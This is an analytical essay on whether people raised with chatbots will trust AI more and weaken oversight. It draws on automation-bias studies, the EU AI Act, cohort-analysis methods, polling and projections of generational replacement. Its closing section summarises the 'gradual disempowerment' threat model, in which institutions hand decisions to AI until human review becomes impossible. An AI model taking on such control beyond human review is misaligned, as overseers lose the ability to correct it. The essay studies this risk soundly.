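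Aviation regulators were slow to respond. A 1996 FAA report identified problems with how crews managed automation, 26 years before the circular. But the regulators did not have to wait for a generation of pilots who distrusted autopilots. A hospital could similarly require its doctors to read some scans with the AI switched off, regardless of their age or how much they trust it.

### When the EU's duty applies

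The EU's AI Act includes a duty to help human overseers remain aware of automation bias, but it does not apply yet. It starts in December 2027 for the high-risk uses in Annex III, which include employment and education, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. The law firm White & Case's summary, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, lists medical devices among those products, so the later date probably covers most software that marks tumours or polyps.

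Lawmakers postponed both dates in July 2026 to give businesses more time, because many of the technical standards were unfinished. They also softened a separate duty on AI literacy. Companies no longer have to ensure that staff who work with AI understand it well enough, but they must still take measures to support that understanding.

*Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act's awareness duty will be hard to enforce, and that it focuses on providers and neglects how a system's design and setting cause the bias. Awareness may also not help novices much, because a junior radiologist who knows about automation bias still has to work out which 12 of the 40 suggestions are wrong.

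The Act requires more than awareness for one use, identifying people remotely, for example by their faces. The oversight article in the European Commission's text forbids the user to act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, though EU or national law can waive this for police and border control. How much the second person adds depends on who the two people are. If pairs of readers responded to wrong AI suggestions as Dratsch's radiologists did, and made their mistakes independently, two inexperienced readers would both be wrong about 64% of the time when the AI was wrong (0.802 × 0.802), and two very experienced readers about 30%.

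## Is the difference due to generation, age or the times?

A single poll can't separate the effects of age and birth year, and repeating it in later years helps less than one might expect. Fosse and Winship (2019), in *Analyzing Age-Period-Cohort Data*, report that researchers still don't agree on how to analyse such data, despite hundreds of articles and dozens of books on the subject.

### One table, two explanations

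A person's birth year equals the survey year minus their age, so no study can compare two people who are the same age in the same year but come from different cohorts. Researchers call this the *identification problem*.

Suppose pollsters ask people in three different years whether they usually accept a chatbot's answer without checking it. These invented figures are the percentages who say yes:

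| Age | 2026 | 2046 | 2066 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 60 | 30 | 30 | 30 |

The obvious explanation is that people become more careful as they get older. On this explanation, the share who don't check AI output falls by half a percentage point with each year of age, and neither birth year nor calendar year matters.

A cohort explanation fits equally well. Suppose ageing has no effect, but each cohort is half a point less careful than the one born a year earlier. Suppose also that the times make everyone half a point more careful each year, perhaps because of news stories about chatbots' mistakes. People born in 2006 then start at 50% in 2026 and fall to 40% by 2046 and 30% by 2066. People born in 2026 are 10 points less careful than those born in 2006, but the times make everyone 10 points more careful between 2026 and 2046, so they also start at 50%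 when they turn 20.

The same swap works for any straight-line trend. Let *a*, *p* and *c* be the number of points that each year of age, each calendar year and each later birth year add to the share. Since age − survey year + birth year is always zero, we can add any multiple *v* of it without changing the result. Leaving out a constant,

share = *a* × age + *p* × survey year + *c* × birth year
= (*a* + *v*) × age + (*p* − *v*) × survey year + (*c* + *v*) × birth year.

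In the table, the age explanation has *a* = −0.5, with *p* and *c* both zero. Setting *v* to 0.5 gives the cohort explanation, with *a* = 0, *p* = −0.5 and *c* = 0.5. Every other value of *v* fits the table too, and polling more people wouldn't help identify the right one.

Fosse and Winship note that if all the trends continue in a straight line, the forecast is the same whichever explanation is right. The explanation matters when one of the trends stops. Suppose the news stories stop after 2066 and the times no longer make people more careful. Nothing changes if the age explanation is right, but if the cohort explanation is right, every figure in the table will be 10 points higher by 2086.

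### What narrows the answer

According to Fosse and Winship's *The Anatomy of Cohort Analysis* (2023), repeated surveys can measure two combinations of these effects without further assumptions. One is how a cohort changes as it gets older, which combines age and period effects. The other is how today's 20-year-olds differ from the 20-year-olds of the past, which combines cohort and period effects. The demographer Norman Ryder, whose 1965 essay is the most cited work on cohorts, called separating all three effects "a question without an answer" and thought researchers should settle for these two combinations.

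Even these two trends are more informative than a single poll. Fosse and Winship used General Social Survey answers from the 1970s to the 2010s to study how strongly 63,128 Americans identified with a political party. People became more attached to a party over their lives, while each new cohort tended to be less attached than the one before. A single poll would have shown only that older people were more partisan.

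A panel survey interviews the same people repeatedly, so it shows which individuals changed. But those people get older as the times change, so it can't separate the effects of age from those of period either.

To go further, researchers have to make an assumption that the data can't confirm. In the invented table, *a* + *p* = −0.5 and *c* + *p* = 0. If we assume that the times are not making people more careful, *p* is zero or more, so *a* must be −0.5 or lower and *c* must be zero or lower. This rules out the cohort explanation. Someone who thinks well-publicised chatbot failures are making everyone warier will reject the assumption, but it is at least explicit. Fosse and Winship recommend this approach, which they call bounding, and warn that more complicated methods can rest on assumptions that are hard to justify.

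Sudden breaks are easier to detect than steady trends, because only straight-line effects of generation, age and the times can be swapped for one another. The generational forecast implies something like a break. If growing up with chatbots matters, people born from about 2015 should differ from those born slightly earlier by more than neighboring cohorts usually do. A break caused by age would stay at the same age, and one caused by the times would appear at every age at once. A cohort break would move up the age range by one year every year. Pollsters could start looking for it among adults in about 2033, although it may be blurred because children born between 2008 and 2014 also used chatbots for part of their schooling.

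### How fast use is changing

The recent rise in chatbot use is mostly a period effect. Pew Research Center gives these percentages of American adults who use chatbots:

| Age | 2024 | 2026 | Rise (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 55 | 66 | 11 |
| 30–49 | 41 | 61 | 20 |
| 50–64 | 25 | 42 | 17 |
| 65+ | 12 | 23 | 11 |

People moving between age groups can't explain increases this large. Over two years, about a tenth of the people aged 30 to 49 turned 50 and left the group, and a similar number turned 30 and joined it. Even if every newcomer used chatbots and nobody who left did, use would have risen by only about 10 percentage points. At least half the rise must have come from people who were in the group all along, and they are unlikely to have taken up chatbots because they were two years older.

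Pew changed its question between the two surveys. In 2024 it asked people who had heard of chatbots whether they had ever used one, and in 2026 it asked whether they ever use one. Someone who tried ChatGPT once and gave up would probably answer yes to the old question and no to the new one, so the figures may understate the growth.

By 2026, each older group had roughly matched or passed the 2024 level of the next younger group. People aged 50 to 64, for instance, were at 42%, compared with 41% for those aged 30 to 49 in 2024. This looks more like a delay than a lasting difference between generations. But the gap between the youngest and oldest groups was 43 points in both years, and two surveys can't show whether people over 65 will eventually catch up.

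### How fast opinions are changing

Opinions about AI's effects have moved about as quickly. Quinnipiac University asked Americans several of the same questions in April 2025 and March 2026. This table shows how the percentages changed:

| Generation | Expect more harm than good in daily life | Expect fewer jobs | Trust AI's information most or almost all of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gen Z | 42 → 55 | 61 → 81 | 30 → 26 |
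| Millennials | 40 → 52 | 61 → 71 | 28 → 25 |
| Gen X | 42 → 57 | 56 → 67 | 22 → 21 |
| Baby boomers | 51 → 58 | 56 → 66 | 12 → 15 |
| Born 1928–1945 | 43 → 48 | 33 → 57 | 9 → 6 |
| All adults | 44 → 55 | 56 → 70 | 22 → 21 |

The share of all adults who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose by 11 points in less than a year. That rise was larger than the gap between Gen Z and baby boomers, which shrank from 9 points to 3.

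Some of the increase came from people who had previously had no opinion. Among those who did give an opinion, the share of Gen Z who expected more harm went from 47% to 60%, while the share of baby boomers hardly changed, at 63% and then 64%. So in April 2025 a pollster could have reported that Gen Z was the optimistic generation, and by the following March that was no longer true. (The margin of error on the change for Gen Z is about 9 points.)

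Gen Z's unusual pessimism about jobs is recent. In 2025 they were 5 percentage points more likely than baby boomers to expect fewer jobs, and a year later the gap was 15 points. Gen Z were already teenagers or adults when the gap widened, so their upbringing can't explain the change.

Trust in AI's information, by contrast, barely changed among all adults from 2025 to 2026. The change was much smaller than the 11-point gap between Gen Z and baby boomers in 2026. That gap was 18 points in 2025, but the 7-point fall could easily be chance. Trust also stayed flat while the share of Americans who had used AI to research a topic rose from 37% to 51%, which is slight evidence against the idea that using AI makes people trust it. These figures are consistent with a lasting difference in trust between generations, though one year is a short time to look for change.

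Gallup's *The AI Paradox* (2026) similarly found that Gen Z's feelings about AI had become more negative. It surveyed 1,572 Americans aged 14 to 29 between February 24 and March 4, 2026, reaching most of the teenagers through their parents. The share who said AI made them feel hopeful fell nine points in a year, to 18%. Axios' *Gen Z's fading AI hype* (2026) reports that excitement fell from 36% to 22%. Anger rose nine points to 31%, while anxiety held steady at about 42%.

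Young people became less hopeful about AI even though about half used it at least once a week in both years. Even among daily users, the share who felt hopeful fell 11 points to 38%. The share of young people who thought AI helps them work faster also fell, from 66% to 56%, so part of the change may reflect experience with the tools.

The falls in hope and excitement are about as large as the differences between young and old in the American polls, such as the 13-point gap in Pew's survey over whether AI will harm society. The comparison is loose because hope is not the same as trust, and Gallup didn't ask older people these questions. Still, such a large change in one year shows that young people's feelings about AI aren't yet settled.

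### Do early attitudes last?

Opinions that are changing quickly now could still settle later. Many sociologists and psychologists think that people form their basic attitudes when they are young and mostly keep them. Krosnick and Alwin, in *Aging and Susceptibility to Attitude Change*, tested two versions of this idea using American election surveys that repeatedly interviewed the same people between 1956 and 1980. The *impressionable years* hypothesis is that people change their attitudes easily in late adolescence and early adulthood, and much less easily afterwards. The *increasing persistence* hypothesis is that people gradually become more resistant to change throughout their lives. The results favoured the impressionable years hypothesis. Later research with large samples has found that people become less persuadable in middle age, but more persuadable again in old age.

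If the impressionable years hypothesis applies to AI, it complicates the generational forecast in two ways. Gen Z are in those years now and are becoming gloomier about AI, so wariness might be the attitude that lasts. The hypothesis also concerns late adolescence and early adulthood, not childhood. A child who was 9 in 2026 will be 18 in about 2035, and could still revise whatever they picked up from a chatbot at primary school.

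Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, tested whether adults make lasting changes to their attitudes at all. They compared two models of how someone answers the same question in successive interviews:

- *Active updating*: today's answer = the last answer + new influences
- *Settled dispositions*: today's answer = a fixed personal baseline + passing influences

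Suppose the woman with the cold says in 2026 that she would never trust a chatbot about medicines. A chatbot then gives her some good advice, and in 2028 she says she often would. If she is an active updater, "often" is her new starting point, and her answer in 2030 will probably be close to it. If she has a settled disposition, she will tend to drift back towards "never". Distinguishing the two models therefore takes at least three interviews, because either one is consistent with a change between the first two.

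Kiley and Vaisey applied this test to 183 General Social Survey questions about attitudes and behaviour, which the same people answered more than once between 2006 and 2014. The results were mixed but fitted the settled dispositions model better. Most changes were temporary or due to measurement error. Lasting changes were somewhat more common among younger people, as the impressionable years hypothesis predicts.

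This is the best evidence here for the forecast's claim that differences between generations last, but it may not carry over to AI. Kiley and Vaisey found that lasting change was more common for public behaviour and high-profile issues than for private attitudes, and AI has become a high-profile issue. Their questions also covered topics such as politics, race and churchgoing, on which most adults had formed a view long before the first interview. A 65-year-old who first tries a chatbot in 2026 has no old opinion of chatbots to return to. They may have a settled attitude to machines or to experts in general, but the surge in use among people over 50 suggests that such attitudes don't stop them from trying AI.

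Older people also change their views on familiar subjects. In *Population Aging, Intracohort Aging, and Sociopolitical Attitudes*, Danigelis, Hardy and Cutler (2007) analyzed General Social Survey data on 46,510 Americans from 1972 to 2004. They found that as cohorts got older, their views changed more in a liberal direction than a conservative one, which challenges the stereotype that people become rigid or more conservative with age.

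The headline of Live Science's *Busting Myth, People Turn More Liberal With Age* goes too far. Following cohorts over time measures the effects of age and period together (the identification problem), so the results can't show that ageing itself makes people more liberal. The times are a likelier cause. The Wilson Quarterly (2008) reports that both older and younger people became more conservative about premarital sex and divorce, though older people remained more conservative overall than those under 40.

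Slow change is hard to see in a panel that lasts a few years, so these findings don't necessarily conflict with Kiley and Vaisey's. If 1% of the people who held a view gave it up for good each year, almost everybody would look settled in a short panel, but about 26% would have changed their minds after 30 years (1 − 0.99³⁰ ≈ 0.26). The forecast depends on the attitudes of the youngest adults of 2026 holding for roughly that long, until they are nearly 50.

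### Digital natives

People have made confident claims about generations and technology before. In 2001 the American education writer Marc Prensky called young people who had grown up with computers and video games "digital natives". He argued that they thought and processed information fundamentally differently from their teachers, whom he called "digital immigrants". Others wrote of a "Google generation" that had grown up with search engines.

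When researchers checked, they found a much smaller divide. In 2008 a team at University College London examined the idea of the Google generation for the British Library, partly by analysing records of how people used online libraries. People of every age, including professors, searched impatiently and skimmed, habits supposedly typical of the young. The team also found that young people had not become better at judging information as they gained access to more technology. That year, the Australian researchers Sue Bennett, Karl Maton and Lisa Kervin reviewed the evidence on digital natives and found that young people's skills varied too much to support claims about a whole generation.

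The habits were real, but they came with the technology and spread to all its users, so they were a period effect. Chatbots may turn out differently because they usually give people one answer, while a search engine leaves them to choose among sources. The search-engine precedent is also more about how people search, and how skilled they are at it, than about whether they defer.

In a press release about the Gallup survey, the Walton Family Foundation, which helped run it, still calls Gen Z "the digitally native generation". In the same release, the foundation reports that fewer than 20% of Gen Z would choose AI over a person for services such as tutoring, financial advice and customer service.

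## How fast generational replacement changes a public's attitudes

If young Americans keep their greater trust in AI for life, the share of the public that mostly trusts AI's information would rise by only about 5 percentage points in 20 years, because generations replace one another slowly and don't differ much on this question. In several of the best-documented cases, public opinion moved faster than that only because people who were already adults changed their minds.

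### How a public can change when nobody does

A country's average opinion can shift even if no one changes their mind, because old people die and young people who think differently reach adulthood. Sociologists call this *cohort replacement*. In *The Cohort as a Concept in the Study of Social Change*, Ryder (1985, a reprint of the 1965 essay) calls the constant renewal of a population "demographic metabolism". Ryder thought new cohorts could threaten a society's stability but also gave it the chance to transform itself. Average opinion can also shift through *intracohort change*, in which people born in the same period change their views over time.

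Replacement produces a steady trend only under certain conditions, which Davis (2002) sets out in *Did Growing Up In The 1960's Leave a Permanent Mark on Attitudes*. People have to form their attitudes in adolescence, mostly from their families and surroundings. Those surroundings have to change slowly and in one direction, as when each generation of parents has had more schooling than the last. Later events may shift everyone's attitudes, as long as the cohorts keep their positions relative to one another.

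Many writers add that a shock during adolescence permanently affects a cohort's attitudes. Davis lists wars, economic slumps and technological surges as possible shocks. In the forecast about AI, the shock is the arrival of chatbots.

The effects of even very strong shocks can wear off. Davis describes a 1987 study in which Weil used West German surveys to follow people who turned 21 between 1933 and 1949, under Nazi rule or soon after it. At first they supported democratic values less than other Germans did, as the theory predicts, but the difference shrank over time.

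### Splitting a trend in two

To find out how much of a trend comes from replacement, sociologists often use a method that Glenn Firebaugh published in 1989. It needs a survey that has put the same question to new samples of people over many years. The researcher fits this equation to all the answers:

answer = constant + *b* × survey year + *c* × birth year.

Here *b* is how much people born in the same year change, on average, from one year to the next. The other coefficient, *c*, is how much people interviewed in the same year differ if they were born a year apart. Then

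- intracohort change = *b* × years between the first and last surveys
- cohort replacement = *c* × rise in the average birth year of the adults surveyed.

The average birth year of adults shows how far the population has turned over. If their average age stayed the same, their average birth year would rise by one year every year. Americans have been getting older on average, so their average birth year rises slightly more slowly.

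Kranjac and Wagmiller (2021), in *Attitudinal Change, Cohort Replacement, and the Liberalization of Attitudes about Same-sex Relationships*, applied the method to 39,772 answers from the General Social Survey. The share of Americans who said that sex between two adults of the same sex was "not wrong at all" rose from about 12% in 1973 to 58% in 2018. Their estimate of *b* was 0.60 points a year, and *c* was 0.42 points for each later year of birth. Over those 45 years the average birth year rose by about 41 years, so

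- intracohort change = 0.60 × 45 ≈ 27 points
- cohort replacement = 0.42 × 41 ≈ 17 points.

With less rounding, the two contributions add up to about 45 points, slightly less than the actual rise of 47, because straight lines don't fit the data perfectly. People changing their minds accounted for 58% of the rise and generational replacement for 37%.

The method doesn't solve the identification problem, so the replacement figure includes any age effect, and intracohort change mixes ageing with the effect of the times. It also assumes that each later birth year shifts attitudes by the same amount. *America's Liberal Social Climate and Trends* (Hout, 2022) warns that opinions often don't change in straight lines, and that researchers should use linear models with caution, if at all.

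A replacement figure also doesn't explain why younger cohorts differ. When Kranjac and Wagmiller controlled for changes in the population's education, religious attendance, family structure, political views and several other characteristics, the contribution of replacement fell by 46%, while that of intracohort change stayed almost the same. Much of the apparent effect of birth year was therefore associated with other differences between the cohorts. AI training may be one such difference in the case of trust in AI, since it is more common both among younger people and among those who trust AI. Unlike birth year, training can be changed, because employers can train older workers too.

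### One trend, three periods

The mix of replacement and mind-changing can shift a great deal within a single trend. Kranjac and Wagmiller repeated their analysis for three shorter periods (all figures are percentage points):

| Period | Total change | Intracohort change | Cohort replacement | Replacement per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1973–1991 | 3.5 | −4.6 | 4.8 | 0.27 |
| 1991–2002 | 16.9 | 9.6 | 4.9 | 0.45 |
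| 2002–2018 | 26.6 | 21.0 | 8.2 | 0.51 |

Before 1991, younger and more accepting cohorts were replacing older ones, but people within a given cohort were becoming less accepting, so public opinion barely moved. Then people within cohorts began to become more accepting, and by the last period this change accounted for nearly 80% of the rise in acceptance.

Replacement also sped up because the gap between cohorts widened. Each later birth year added 0.28 points in the first period and 0.56 in the last. Even then, replacement moved the public by only about half a point a year on an issue known for dividing young and old.

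A forecast based on generational replacement alone would have badly underestimated the rise in acceptance of same-sex relationships. About 15% of Americans fully accepted them in 1991. Adding 0.27 points a year for 27 years gives about 23% in 2018, but the actual figure was 58%. A forecast that also projected the trend within cohorts would have been even less accurate, predicting almost no change.

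Kranjac and Wagmiller suggest that people changed their minds because the public argument shifted from religion to civil rights, more people had openly gay friends and relatives, and states began to legalise same-sex marriage. Their study was not designed to separate these causes, but all of them could affect a 60-year-old as well as a 20-year-old. Chatbots on phones can also reach people of both ages.

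### Trends that stalled or turned back

Cotter, Hermsen and Vanneman (2011), in *The End of the Gender Revolution?*, found that generational replacement could explain about half of the rise in egalitarian attitudes to gender roles among Americans between 1974 and 1994. The rise then stopped, and differences between cohorts don't explain why.

One contributing factor may be that attitudes stopped changing from one cohort to the next. Hout found that each cohort born up to 1966 was more likely than the one before to reject the idea that men should earn the money while women stay at home. The cohorts born over the next 30 years all held much the same view. This would have slowed the trend but not ended it, since the oldest and most traditional Americans were still dying, so something else must have worked against the trend for a while.

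The Society Pages, a sociology website, reports that support for gender equality began to rise again in the early 2000s after the pause and later passed its earlier peak. In a separate survey of American high school seniors, however, the site describes a reversal on one question, with fewer students disagreeing that men should work and women should take care of the home. The same students strongly agreed that employers should consider women for leadership positions.

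As with attitudes to same-sex relationships, much of the difference between cohorts in gender attitudes reflects the characteristics of their members. Shu and Meagher, in *Beyond the Stalled Gender Revolution*, analysed answers from 45,125 Americans between 1977 and 2016. Changes in individual characteristics accounted for almost 78% of the variation between cohorts, but only 32% of the change over time.

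Attitudes toward marijuana show even more clearly that young people's views may not predict the public's later views. Hout reports that 20% of American adults wanted to legalise it in 1973, compared with half of those born in 1954, who were about 19. Support fell in every cohort during the 1980s, including among the people who had been keenest, although generational replacement alone should have raised it steadily. Only 17% of adults favoured legalisation in 1987, but 67% did by 2018. A forecast based on the teenagers of 1973 would have been wrong for well over a decade before it was right about the direction of change.

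The young people of the 1960s misled forecasters more generally. Davis compared cohorts on 28 attitudes, covering authority, family, free speech, sex and race. On all 28, Americans who turned 16 in the 1960s were more liberal than those who turned 16 in the 1950s. The next cohorts were more conservative than the 1960s group on 18 of the 28, so a forecaster who expected the trend to continue would have been wrong about those 18. These comparisons don't adjust for education or for when people answered the questions, though a forecaster at the time would have had similarly unadjusted figures.

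### Which attitudes wait for replacement

Despite these exceptions, differences between cohorts are common. Hout examined 283 General Social Survey questions, each asked at least four times over 20 years or more. For 195 of them (69%), differences between cohorts were larger than changes within cohorts.

This doesn't mean that replacement caused most of the movement on 69% of the questions. Hout measured how closely people's answers go with birth year once survey year is taken into account, and the reverse, on a scale from 0 to 1. A question can show wide and lasting differences between cohorts even in a period when most of the public's movement comes from people changing their minds. Some examples:

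| | Differences between cohorts | Changes within cohorts |
|---|---|---|
| Using a computer | 0.35 | 0.13 |
| Whether premarital sex is wrong | 0.29 | 0.07 |
| Whether same-sex relations are wrong | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Legalising marijuana | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| Confidence in Congress | 0.11 | 0.25 |
| Confidence in the press | 0.04 | 0.22 |

Americans' attitudes toward premarital sex changed almost entirely through generational replacement. In the early 1970s, 62% of Americans born before 1915 thought premarital sex was always wrong, while 51% of those born in 1954 thought it was not wrong at all. Neither group's views changed much afterwards.

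Computer use is the nearest precedent for AI in the table, and it supports the forecast. People born later used computers more, and the differences between most cohorts were larger than the change within them between 2000 and 2018. But using computers is different from trusting them. The survey also had no questions about computers until 2000, when they were already common, so it missed the years when adults of all ages were starting to use them, which is the stage chatbots are at now.

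Confidence in institutions, by contrast, rises and falls in people of all ages at about the same time. Confidence in banks fell from 1973 to 1989, recovered in the 1990s and fell again from 2002 to 2012. Views on military spending can move even faster. Hout reports that the share of Americans who thought the country spent too little on defence rose from 11% as the Vietnam War was ending to 60% in 1980.

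*Testing the Demographic Theory of Attitude Change* (Davis, 1998) applied Firebaugh's method to ten groups of attitudes measured between 1972 and 1996. Replacement affected all ten, but to very different degrees. It accounted for all of the growth in tolerance of unpopular speakers, about two-thirds of the change in white Americans' racial attitudes, and a little over a third of the change in attitudes to family life. On sexual morality, younger cohorts were more permissive but people became stricter over time, so the average hardly changed.

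One of Davis's groups of questions combined happiness with whether other people are fair, helpful and trustworthy. Scores fell over the period, and generational replacement accounted for nearly 90% of the fall. Trust in other people therefore seems to change as generations are replaced, unlike confidence in institutions, which changes with conditions at the time.

Trust in AI could change the way trust in people does or the way confidence in institutions does. A chatbot talks like a person, but a company makes it and the news reports its failures. In the survey of 47 countries, confidence in laws and institutions was the strongest predictor of trust in AI, so trust in AI will probably change more like confidence in institutions. If so, scandals and successes will affect it more than generational replacement does.

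Davis's main question was whether changes in people's backgrounds can explain changes in their attitudes. The share of adults whose mothers had worked after marrying rose by 22.4 points between 1972 and 1996, and these adults were about 12.4 points more likely than others to approve of married women working. Their growing numbers would therefore have raised approval by

0.224 × 12.4 ≈ 2.8 points.

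Approval actually rose by 16.6 points, so this one change in background explains about a sixth of the trend. When Davis picked the most powerful characteristic for each of 47 attitudes, usually the person's own or their parents' education, it explained about a third of the typical trend. That estimate is generous because Davis chose the best of 20 characteristics after seeing the results.

How easily people can talk about a subject may also matter. For *Opinions on Hard-to-Discuss Topics Change More via Cohort Replacement* (Restrepo Ochoa and Vaisey, 2024), 802 people in eight countries rated how difficult most of their compatriots would find it to discuss each of 56 survey questions. Suicide, euthanasia and abortion were among the hardest topics. Restrepo Ochoa and Vaisey then used two models to predict answers to the World Values Survey from 1981 to 2020. One used cohort alone, and the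 other also let each cohort's opinion drift over time. The ratio of the first model's predictive power to the second's is close to 1 if cohorts keep their opinions and close to 0 if all cohorts start out alike and move together.

The ratio tended to be higher for topics that were harder to discuss. When a topic was one standard deviation more sensitive, its ratio was about 0.15 higher, which Restrepo Ochoa and Vaisey describe as a small effect. People may hold opinions on sensitive topics more deeply, or they may rarely hear anyone disagree, but the study can't distinguish between these explanations. Like Hout, the two researchers found that confidence in institutions changes mostly within cohorts.

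Some attitudes are exceptions because the generations agree on them, so replacement can't change them. *Does support for the legal right to an abortion differ across generations* reports only minimal differences between American generations. Opinion still turned against legal abortion in the 1980s, in favour in the 1990s, sharply against around 2000 and gradually in favour again since.

People talk freely about AI at work and at dinner, so older adults have many chances to hear other views and revise their own. Relying on a chatbot for comfort may be harder to admit, so that habit could change more slowly.

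### What replacement would do to trust in AI

Attitudes to AI don't yet have the decades of repeated surveys that Firebaugh's method needs. But a simple calculation gives an idea of the speed. The yearly change from replacement is roughly

share of adults replaced × (share who agree among those entering − share who agree among those leaving).

If about 4.2 million people turn 18 each year in an adult population of about 265 million, newcomers make up 1.6% of adults. (In Davis's data, people born after 1954 went from 1% of adults to 50% in 24 years, or about 2 points a year, but they included much of the baby boom.) In the Quinnipiac University poll of March 2026, 26% of Gen Z trusted AI's information most or almost all of the time. The people leaving are mostly baby boomers and the generation before them, at 15% and 6%, so 10% is a reasonable figure for them. That gives

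0.016 × (26 − 10) ≈ 0.26 points a year,

or about 5 points in 20 years, taking the public from 21% to 26%.

Firebaugh's formula gives a slightly lower answer. The Gen Z adults in the poll were born about 47 years after the baby boomers, on average, and were 11 points more trusting, a difference of 0.23 points per birth year. Kranjac and Wagmiller's figures imply that the average birth year of American adults rises by about 0.92 years each year, so the public's trust would rise by 0.21 points a year, or about 4 points in 20 years.

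Both answers assume that each new cohort will be more trusting than the last. If future 18-year-olds are only as trusting as Gen Z, the gap will shrink as baby boomers come to account for most deaths, and the public's level of trust cannot rise above 26%. The figure for Gen Z is also uncertain by about 7 points either way, and that uncertainty alone means the 20-year change could be anywhere between 3 and 7 points.

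The same calculation gives different results for other questions. This table uses a replacement rate of 1.6% throughout, although other countries' rates differ:

| Question | Entering (%) | Leaving (%) | Points a year | Points in 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly trust AI's information (US) | 26 | 10 | +0.26 | +5 |
| Trust AI (Britain) | 59 | 18 | +0.66 | +13 |
| Expect AI to harm society (US) | 48 | 35 | +0.21 | +4 |
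| The same, among people with a view | 52 | 44 | +0.13 | +3 |
| The same as the third row, if newcomers answer like today's teenagers | 26 | 35 | −0.14 | −3 |

Based on Edelman's British figures, the share of adults who trust AI would rise substantially, from 36% to nearly half. If the forecast's arithmetic works anywhere, it is more likely to work in Britain than in the United States.

Judging by Pew Research Center's survey of adults, generational replacement would make Americans more critical of AI's effect on society. Replacement could therefore make the public slightly more trusting of AI's answers but also slightly more worried about its effects. The last row shows that this projection is fragile. If today's less pessimistic teenagers keep their view, replacement will make the public less critical, but if they turn against AI when they start looking for work, it will make the public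 more critical.

The forecast is mainly about deference, where there may be no generational gap to put into the formula. The experiments on following advice found no gap, but in the surveys on delegation in Britain and Japan, support was about 0.01 points lower on a five-point scale for each additional year of age. If that difference came entirely from birth year, and the average birth year rose as fast as in the United States, support would rise by about 0.18 points in 20 years. The British average would go from 1.40 to about 1.6, still far closer to "do not support at all" than to the middle of the scale.

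Adults changing their minds can easily outweigh a replacement effect of this size. The share of Americans who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose by 11 points between April 2025 and March 2026. At 0.2 points a year, replacement would take more than 50 years to produce the same change.

### If the gap closes, or children differ more

Public trust would rise more slowly, or not at all, if people lose trust as they age. If the whole gap between young and old were an age effect, newcomers would still add 0.26 points a year, but everyone else would become less trusting as they aged, which would subtract about 0.26 points. Public trust would then stay the same, as attitudes toward same-sex relationships nearly did between 1973 and 1991. If half the gap were an age effect, trust would rise half as fast as it would without one.

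Children raised with AI could also differ from today's Gen Z by much more than Gen Z differs from its elders. People born from 2015 on will start to turn 18 in 2033. Suppose half of them mostly trust AI's information, about twice the share among Gen Z. From 2033 the public would move by

0.016 × (50 − 10) = 0.64 points a year,

which is faster than replacement ever moved attitudes to same-sex relationships in Kranjac and Wagmiller's three periods. These are the results for 2046 under different assumptions, starting from 21% in 2026:

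| Assumption | Public who mostly trust AI's information in 2046 (%) |
|---|---|
| The whole gap fades with age | 21 |
| Half the gap fades with age | 24 |
| The gap lasts | 26 |
| It lasts, and 50% of people born from 2015 on trust AI | 31 |
| It lasts, and all people born from 2015 on trust AI | 42 |

The last row is an extreme case in which everyone who turns 18 from 2033 onwards trusts AI and never stops. Even in that case, most American adults would not trust AI in 2046. Adults who trust AI would become a majority only in the early 2050s.

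The rate of turnover also gives the forecast a date. At 1.6% a year from 2033, people born in 2015 or later will make up half of American adults in about 2064. At the faster pace of the baby boom, they would do so in the late 2050s. By then the oldest of them will be in their forties and will have had a quarter of a century as adults to change their minds about AI.

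## Would a more trusting public mean weaker oversight?

Public trust in AI can weaken oversight only if it changes what people do. Voters may stop rewarding politicians who regulate AI, officials may stop questioning its advice, and users may stop reporting its mistakes. But oversight can also lapse when most people distrust AI, if checking it takes too much time or money.

### From attitudes to oversight

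Policy doesn't automatically follow majority opinion. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that in a September 2026 poll by the Associated Press and NORC, about 8 in 10 US adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Only about half said the same about promoting innovation, and slightly fewer about competing with China. President Trump nevertheless opposed slowing AI development because China might gain an advantage, and 67% of adults disapproved of his handling of AI. Generational replacement would raise trust in the United States by roughly 5 points over 20 years, which might not change policy much if policy can differ this much from what most people want.

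Officials who grow up with AI could affect oversight sooner than voters who do. Many congressional aides are in their twenties and thirties, so people born around 2015 could be drafting bills and briefings by the late 2030s. If an aide copies a chatbot's summary without checking it, a senator who distrusts AI may still base a vote on its errors. But older officials may already rely on AI in this way, since executives in the Charter survey were more likely than their staff to trust AI over their own judgement.

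Users' complaints expose some errors that testing misses. Suppose a chatbot gives 20 people the same wrong answer about decongestants, and each has a 5% chance of discovering the mistake and reporting it. The chance that at least one of them does so is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%.

If an AI error reaches 20 people and each has a 5% chance of catching and reporting it, the chance of at least one report is about 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰). If people checked half as often, that chance would fall to about 40% (1 − 0.975²⁰). But if the error reached 10,000 people, the company could expect about 500 reports at the higher rate and 250 at the lower, and either number would be enough to reveal the problem. Less checking would mainly let rare errors survive, and in medicine a rare error can be deadly.

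### How control could slip away

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could lose control of their institutions without AI seizing it. People now influence institutions by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, but also because institutions need their work. A government that depends on its citizens for taxes, soldiers and officials can't ignore them for long.

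AI would gradually remove that dependence. Companies would hand over more of their decisions because AI can make decisions faster and more cheaply, and those that kept strict human oversight would fall behind their competitors. Governments would then collect more of their revenue from AI profits and less from wages. Politicians would ask AI which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law is. Oversight boards might still exist, but could be unable to review AI's decisions without using more AI. Each change would make the next harder to resist, because companies could spend their growing wealth on influencing politics and public opinion.

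Oversight can weaken even if people don't trust AI more than they should. Suppose an insurer pays someone $10 to review each claim that an AI has decided, and every error the reviewer catches saves the company $500. Reviews save the insurer money only if they catch errors in more than 2% of claims (10 ÷ 500). If the AI is wrong in only 0.5% of cases, a review saves at most $2.50 on average and still costs $10. These costs are the same whether or not the manager trusts AI. Customers whose claims the AI wrongly refuses may lose far more than $500, but the insurer doesn't bear those losses.

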